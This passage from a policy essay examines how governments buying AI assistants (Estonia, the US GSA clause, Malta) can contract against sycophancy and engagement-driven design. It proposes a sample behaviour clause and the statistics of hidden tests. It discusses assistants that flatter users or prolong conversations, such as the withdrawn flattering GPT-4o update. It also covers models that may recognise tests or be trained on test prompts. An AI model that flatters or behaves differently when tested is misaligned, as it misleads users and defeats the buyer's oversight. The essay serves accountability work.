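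Saadjärv said that at first students "didn't like [the app] at all" because they were used to quick answers. About 900 students tried it between October and December 2025, and according to Apolitical, they liked being asked questions and were glad that nobody would train a model on their conversations. The app may have improved in between, or students may be more patient when they are testing something for their school than when they have an essay due.

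The rest of the pilot's students got access in late January 2026, after Estonia changed the law to let schools use AI applications in lessons. By March, 7,700 had activated an account, and just under half of them, about 3,800, used it each week. That is 19 per cent of the students in the pilot. This was only two months in, and the comparison with commercial tools is rough because the 64 to 90 per cent figure doesn't measure weekly use. Still, most students who used AI for schoolwork were evidently not using this app every week.

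Teachers, who received premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, adopted theirs faster. Apolitical reports that 71 per cent had activated them by March and that 3,523 used them weekly, up from 1,456 in December. But 71 per cent of 4,900 teachers is about 3,480, which is fewer than the reported weekly users, perhaps because some teachers use both products and are counted twice. Teachers had also had access since the autumn and received training, so the difference can't all be due to the questions.

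Any rule that makes an assistant less convenient can drive users away, and it affects only those who stay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict tutor raises a regular user's exam mark by 10 points, but only one student in five uses it. The average gain across the school is 2 points. A milder tutor that gives the answer after one honest attempt might raise a user's mark by only 5 points but attract three students in five, for an average gain of 3. A buyer who compared the two in a laboratory would choose the strict one. The strict tutor's real effect could be even smaller than 2 points, because the students who keep using it may be those who would have done the work anyway.

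Visak told Eesti Elu, an Estonian-Canadian newspaper, that competing with the tools students use at home would be "a pointless effort". The programme also doesn't aim to increase use for its own sake. That is sensible for anyone worried about engagement, but it leaves the ministry without a way to judge how little use is too little. If use stays low, a government that has to justify €4 million will be tempted to make the app a bit more obliging, which is the same incentive a company has.

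A rule against flattery might drive away fewer users than Estonia's rule against ready-made answers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people making practical decisions hardly cared how far the chatbot took their side, whereas a student certainly cares whether she gets an essay or a question about one. But people who want comfort after a quarrel might well leave, and in Malta they could switch to the ordinary free version of ChatGPT on the same phone in seconds.

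Apolitical's figures cover only take-up. The University of Tartu, working with Stanford University and OpenAI, is running a large randomised trial that uses standardised tests and students' chat logs to measure learning, motivation and persistence. Apolitical expected findings before the end of 2026. OpenAI is helping to evaluate a product it supplies, which is a reason to publish the data and the analysis plan.

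Estonia extended the programme before it had the results. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a European Union website, said the plan for September 2026 was to add vocational schools and a new intake of tenth-graders, with 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers. Eurydice, the EU's education information network, reported the expansion in November.

### The American clause

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for the agencies, issued guidance in December on what contractors must document and disclose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA) then had to turn the policy into contract language, and it wrote three versions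 of the resulting clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, within a year.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft, released for comment in March, required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that an AI system was truthful, acknowledged uncertainty and stayed politically neutral. The system was not to favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The government could run its own automated tests at any time and keep them secret. It would test the assistant as government staff used it, with the product's own instructions and safeguards in place.

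In June GSA narrowed the clause in most respects but tightened the duty on bias. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, point out that GSA removed the words "commercial efforts", so contractors would have to "ensure" compliance. In return, GSA would have to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before charging it for removing the system. GSA would also have to disclose enough about its tests for the contractor to understand what had gone wrong.

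FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026) reports that contractors at a listening session in July objected to the neutrality standard itself as subjective and ill-defined. Menaka Kalaskar of Palantir, a data and software company, called the deadlines for reporting changes "unworkable" for online software. She warned that agencies might have to buy the most advanced models outside GSA's contracts.

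More than 75 written comments followed. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a trade coalition's complaint that contractors cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, partly because it would make platform providers responsible for models they don't control. A small English edtech supplier could make the same complaint.

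Companies had a reasonable objection about neutrality, even though they usually resist new obligations. If an official asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, one reader may find a summary of economists' disagreement balanced and another may find it evasive. A tester therefore has to decide what a neutral answer looks like before marking any. Flattery is easier to test for, because a tester can check whether an answer shifts with the user's opinion without deciding which opinion is right.

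GSA announced the final version on 28 September, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The table draws on GSA's first draft, the two law firms' accounts of the June draft, and the account of the final text in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the unbiased AI principles | Ensure that it follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
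| Political content | No favouring of ideological dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example | The same ban without the example | No ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removing the system | Reasonable costs, without a cap | Reasonable costs, up to a percentage that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25 per cent of the affected order |

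The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 for new contracts, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. It isn't yet a formal regulation. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an approved departure from its existing rules, which serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a rulemaking. GSA also planned to add it on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service from the developer, and contractors must report their own material violations within 72 hours.

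Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who had warned about agencies' weak position at renewal, welcomed the changes. She thought they reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and contractually. But Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, notes that contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though GSA has deleted the list of principles.

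Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, considered the final text much less harmful than the drafts, but still worried that an official could use even the duty of accuracy to coerce a vendor. His concern matters to anyone who wants governments to control how assistants treat people, because officials who can test an assistant and suspend it at will could use that power for purposes other than stopping flattery.

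The clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, which is too short a time to judge its effect.

### How far the American clause covers flattery

GSA's first draft contained nothing about flattery or prolonged use, and the changes that lawyers and reporters describe in later versions dealt with other matters. But the duty of accuracy covers part of the problem. If an employee asks whether the travel rules let her fly business class, says she is fairly sure they do, and the assistant wrongly agrees, that is the kind of error the contractor must make reasonable efforts to prevent. The duty probably doesn't cover an assistant that calls her dull memo superb or ends every reply with a teaser.

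The government may assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". Those other factors could include sycophancy and replies that delay a user's goodbye, so GSA could test for both without changing the wording. It could suspend an assistant that did badly. Contractors have no specific duty to avoid either behaviour, but the prospect of losing a department's staff as users might be enough to deter them.

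Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's behavioural constraints or makes its answers less truthful. That would help with a slow decline, but less with a sudden one. A notice sent seven days after the flattering GPT-4o update would have met the deadline, but OpenAI had already withdrawn the update by then. The first draft also required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days if it was a major version and 15 if it was minor. An agency could have used that time to check whether the new model was more flattering.

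The rules on data may do more to discourage design for engagement than the rules on behaviour. GSA's first draft barred contractors from using government data to train models for other customers or to guide their marketing, sales and other business decisions, and Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft kept both bans. The final version also defines "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used a model and that reveal how it works. If these records include how often federal employees return to an assistant, and if the bans apply to them, a developer could not use those figures to choose which version of the assistant to release.

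The limit on liability is poorly suited to access deals. A quarter of an order's value may be a serious sum when an agency pays full price, but at Google's price of 47 cents per agency it is about 12 cents.

### Malta and the other national deals

Malta's agreement with OpenAI is still confidential, so the public can't check whether it contains a behaviour clause. The economy minister offered to show it privately to Darren Carabott, an opposition member, which would let him check. In India, companies made the offers, and no public authority was there to ask for such a clause.

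A Maltese 14-year-old who finishes the course can choose ordinary ChatGPT Plus. If an English school gave a pupil of the same age an assistant, the Department for Education would expect the assistant to limit her time on it, report to her teacher and avoid flattery.

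## How a behaviour clause could be written and enforced

To protect that 14-year-old, Malta's lawyers would have to describe good conduct precisely enough for a court to recognise a breach. Economists have long studied the more general problem of writing a contract when the buyer can measure or describe only part of what it wants. Two of their results apply directly to access deals.

### Rewards for what a buyer can count

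*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about teachers' pay. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may work harder on basic skills but spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and a job done without it is worthless to her. On a fixed fee, he will still do a reasonable amount of work, and he doesn't mind how he divides his hours, so he follows her wishes. If she adds a bonus for speed, however small, every hour he spends on detail costs him money, so he puts all his time into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case has no bonus.

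Suppose Malta paid OpenAI for each active user, or renewed the deal only if the count was high. A team has 100 days to divide between bringing Maltese users back and getting the assistant to correct their mistakes. If the value to Malta is the square root of the product of the two numbers of days, an even split is worth 50, spending 90 days on bringing users back and 10 on corrections is worth 30, and spending all 100 on bringing users back is worth nothing. Payment by active users pushes the team towards the last option.

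A real developer would not go that far, because it also cares about its reputation and because accurate answers bring some users back. The danger is greatest where users can't tell whether an answer was right.

### Quality that a contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a service itself rather than hire a contractor. Their main case is prisons. A contractor can save money by hiring cheaper guards without breaching the contract, because no contract can cover every situation. Both sides may see that quality has fallen, but neither can prove it to a court.

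For example, suppose a contractor can spend €1 million on finding savings, which cuts its costs by €4 million and lowers quality by an amount worth €1 million to the public. Or it can spend €4 million, which cuts its costs by €8 million and lowers quality by an amount worth €4 million. The contractor chooses the second plan because it gains €4 million, compared with €3 million from the first. After subtracting the lost quality, the first plan is worth €2 million to the contractor and the public combined, and the second is worth nothing.

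A developer could likewise send more of Malta's questions to a cheaper model that gives in to users more easily, without breaching a contract that promised only access to ChatGPT Plus. It could also make the assistant more habit-forming under the same contract, though it would then gain future revenue instead of cutting a cost.

Hart and colleagues' result is a reason to specify more, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's implies that whatever the buyer rewards will draw effort away from everything else. A clause can ease the conflict between them by setting a minimum standard and paying nothing extra for a better score, so that a supplier that has passed gains nothing by making its assistant even blunter.

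Hart and colleagues also stress that it matters who decides what a contract leaves open. Estonia can decide some of these matters for its AI Leap app. The buyer of a ready-made product could gain a little of this control through a right to approve updates, but it would then get improvements later than everyone else.

### The parts of a clause

A clause should ban conduct that a tester can see in a transcript, such as asking a question after the user says goodbye, and avoid terms that depend on the supplier's purpose. It should also cover groundless criticism, because otherwise a supplier could pass a test for flattery with an assistant that criticises everything.

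The supplier should know the method and see some sample prompts, but not the full test. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating. A developer could do something similar by training on the test prompts. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, has set a public precedent for hidden tests by starting to test volunteered models on data that their developers can't see, although the programme launched with only three tests and results from a single model.

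Keeping prompts secret is harder with a commercial assistant because the supplier receives every prompt. The tester would need accounts that look like ordinary users' accounts and would have to use each prompt only once.

The clause also needs a threshold and a new test at every update. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy GSA's combination of notice, access to the new model and buyer-run tests. A buyer who receives only notice knows that the model will change, but not whether it will get worse.

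Usage data would help the buyer interpret the results. If the failure rate and the number of messages per conversation both rise after an update, the buyer has good reason to look more closely.

Another part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper supports banning the supplier from using retention to choose the buyer's version. An employer who can't measure the main job well can still ban activities that compete with it. Many offices ban private phone calls, for example, because a complete ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 per cent of working hours. Such a ban can be worthwhile even when the forbidden activity has some value. Selecting for retention has some, since people sometimes return because an assistant has improved. An auditor could check compliance by reading the supplier's records of why it released each version.

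The ban has a large gap. A rule about Maltese users' data would not have stopped the flattering model of April 2025, because OpenAI tested it on ordinary ChatGPT users. A test before the update reached Malta might have stopped it.

Finally, the clause needs a remedy, which should start with a chance to fix the problem, as in GSA's June draft. For an assistant, the quickest fix is usually to go back to the last version that passed.

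### A sample clause

This draft is an illustration and does not come from any existing agreement.

1. **Conduct.** The Assistant must not (a) change a factual answer to match an opinion the user has stated; (b) give praise or criticism that the user's work does not support; or (c) ask a question, or hint at further information, after the user says goodbye.
2. **Test.** An independent Tester, whom both parties approve, tests each kind of conduct with 1,000 unrelated prompts. The Supplier receives the method and 100 sample prompts, but not the test prompts.
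3. **Threshold.** The Assistant fails if it breaches the same part of paragraph 1 on 119 or more prompts, and does so again in a second test with new prompts.
4. **Updates.** The Supplier gives the Tester access to the old and new versions for 30 days, and moves the Buyer's users only after the new version passes. It may make urgent security fixes first and have them tested afterwards.
5. **Data.** Every three months the Supplier reports, for each version, the number of users, messages per conversation, and the shares of users who return after one day and after 30 days. It does not report names or conversations.
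6. **Selection.** The Supplier must not use the Buyer's users' return visits, time spent or number of messages to train, choose or configure the Assistant.
7. **Remedy.** If the version in use fails, the Supplier restores the last version that passed within seven days. If it does not, the Buyer may publish the result, inform users, suspend the Assistant and claim the sum fixed at signature.
8. **Opinions.** The Buyer may not use this clause to require or forbid any political, moral or religious view.

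Paragraph 1(b) is the weakest part, because somebody has to judge what a piece of work deserves. The parties could agree on a panel of teachers or editors to mark the sample prompts, and use those marks to check whoever judges the rest.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose an assistant fails on 10 per cent of 1,000 unrelated prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass-or-fail test as

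√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of prompts. Here that comes to 0.95 of a percentage point. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times as large, or about ±1.9 points, so the true rate plausibly lies anywhere between 8.1 and 11.9 per cent.

If a contract set the limit at exactly 10 per cent, an assistant whose true rate is 10 per cent would therefore fail about half the time. The sample clause avoids this by setting the threshold at 119 failures.

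| True failure rate | Chance of 119 or more failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 8% | Almost none |
| 10% | 3% |
| 11% | 19% |
| 12% | 55% |
| 13% | 86% |
| 15% | Over 99% |

Frequent updates make the second test necessary. A supplier that updates its assistant every three weeks faces about 17 rounds of testing a year, each covering three kinds of conduct. If its true failure rate is exactly 10 per cent on all three, it has about a 76 per cent chance of failing at least one test in a year by chance alone. Requiring a second failure on new prompts cuts this to about 4 per cent, but it also means the tests will miss more real problems. If one failure rate rises to 13 per cent, the assistant will fail both tests only about 74 per cent of the time.

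A buyer may also want to know whether a new version is worse than the old one, even if both pass. The number of prompts needed for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 10 to 13 per cent, this gives about 1,770 prompts per version. Detecting a rise half as large, to 11.5 per cent, takes about 6,700. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a calculation of this kind.

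Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because some prompts are hard for any model and comparing answers prompt by prompt removes that source of noise. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, about 890 prompts would be enough. This is another reason to ask for both versions side by side. The tester can then give them the same prompts in the same week, using only prompts the supplier hasn't seen.

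These figures assume that the prompts are unrelated. It is tempting to write 100 scenarios and reword each of them ten times, but an assistant that flatters someone about her poem will probably flatter her when she rephrases the question. The ten results then contain much less information than ten separate scenarios would. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

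1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten wordings and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 1,000 prompts are then worth only about 182 unrelated ones, and the margin grows from ±1.9 to ±4.4 points. To detect the rise from 10 to 13 per cent, the tester would need more than 9,700 prompts per version.

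Real benchmarks have the same problem. Miller measured it with Anthropic's models on DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, and found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was nearly twice the naive one. Malta would have the same problem if it translated each English prompt into Maltese and counted the two versions as independent.

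### Objections from suppliers and buyers

A buyer that pays 47 cents has almost no payment to withhold. But the developer hopes to gain users, a reference for its next customer and a paid renewal, and a public failure would threaten all three. A government can also ask for a performance bond, a sum that the supplier forfeits if it doesn't fix a failure. It should negotiate these terms before its staff or citizens come to depend on the product. The June draft of GSA's clause would have helped limit that dependence. It would have required contractors to support exporting government data in open formats, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

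Even so, a small country might find that no supplier accepts its terms. The Coalition for Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the US government, warned in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that burdensome rules could drive suppliers out of even that market. Malta is a far smaller customer, but it could join other countries in demanding the same clause. They could also share a test and split the cost of writing thousands of prompts.

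The sample clause doesn't require suppliers to retrain a model for each government, which they may say they can't do because one model serves all their customers. The supplier could instead change the assistant's instructions, filter its answers or keep the buyer on an older version. Each option has drawbacks. An older version, for example, may be worse at mathematics or easier to attack. If the seller is only a reseller, the government should get the developer's signature too.

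Users who miss the flattery may also switch to the free version of ChatGPT, especially for personal problems, where the clause won't protect them. Hart and colleagues point out that competition protects quality when consumers can judge it. They consider it plausible that consumers can judge schools, but think they probably can't judge health care. Personal advice seems closer to health care, because people may not discover for months that an answer was bad. So being able to switch doesn't make a clause unnecessary, but it limits how many people the clause can protect.

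Hidden prompts prevent only some gaming, because a model may still recognise a test, as commenters warned at GSA's July hearing. A tester could make the prompts more like ordinary messages, with typing errors and half-explained problems, and compare the results with a sample of real conversations from consenting users. If the assistant flatters people much more often in the real conversations, the buyer shouldn't trust the test. The sample clause doesn't provide for this check, and a government that wanted it would have to protect participants' privacy.

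### Manner and opinions

The most serious objection is that a government buyer that can decide how an assistant talks to people may also try to decide what it tells them. The ban on ideological content that GSA proposed in June and later dropped would have applied to training data, fine-tuning and system prompts, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*.

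Governments use their buying power in disputes that have nothing to do with flattery. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that in early 2026 all US federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company disagreed with the Department of Defense over how the military could use its model. A supplier that has seen such an order will be wary of any clause that makes it easier to issue another.

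A narrow clause reduces the risk. On political questions, the tester only needs to check whether answers change with the user's opinion. For questions with correct answers, the test can stick to arithmetic, train times and other matters that no party disputes. An independent tester and published results would make abuse easier to notice. The sample clause lets the buyer suspend the assistant only after it has failed and the supplier hasn't fixed it.

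An assistant that repeated the government's position to everybody would pass the test, because its answers would never depend on the user's opinion. So a clause against flattery can't protect people from propaganda. Paragraph 8 forbids the buyer from using this clause to request propaganda, but a government could still ask for it through another contract or in private. Courts, journalists and opposition parties would have to deal with that.

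### Changing the payment instead

A buyer could also change what it pays for, so that the developer has less reason to flatter or delay people. The table shows how much the developer's payment would depend on the formula. It uses the same invented figures for the four-message and nine-message assistants that helped a user cancel her gym membership, and assumes 100 such users.

| The buyer pays | Four-message version | Nine-message version |
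|---|---|---|
| 10 cents per message | €40 | €90 |
| €3 for each user who returns the next day | €60 | €78 |
| A flat €75 | €75 | €75 |
| €1 for each solved task | €92 | €92 |
| €1 for each user without regrets after two weeks | €94 | €85 |

The first two formulas pay more for the version that wasted her time. The flat fee and the payment for solved tasks are the same for both versions, though the developer keeps more of the money from the shorter one because it costs less to run. Only the last formula pays more for the better version.

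Paying for outcomes brings back the problem of paying teachers by test scores. If a government pays for solved tasks, the developer will concentrate on tasks that a checker can easily mark as solved, and someone who wants to talk through a difficult decision will bring in little income. The developer may also prefer users who are easy to serve. Hart and colleagues mention a similar fear among critics of private schools, that such schools would find ways to turn away children who are expensive to teach. Paying for the absence of regrets would work only if flattered users reported their regrets.

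Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that such payments work when the buyer can specify and check the quality of the work. They use this to explain why contracts for commercial buildings often include a bonus or penalty tied to the completion date, while contracts for home renovations rarely do. Commercial buyers can check quality, so a builder who rushes can't easily cut corners. An agency that uses an assistant to fill in one standard form is in a similar position, because it can check a random sample of forms and pay only for correct ones.

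A general assistant for a whole population is more like the home renovation, because much of what matters is hard to measure. A flat fee with a minimum standard of behaviour is therefore safer than payment for results. A government that wants both kinds of help could buy them separately, paying per correct form for one product and a flat fee for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend the same division for employees, with the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong rewards for the first don't draw effort away from the second.
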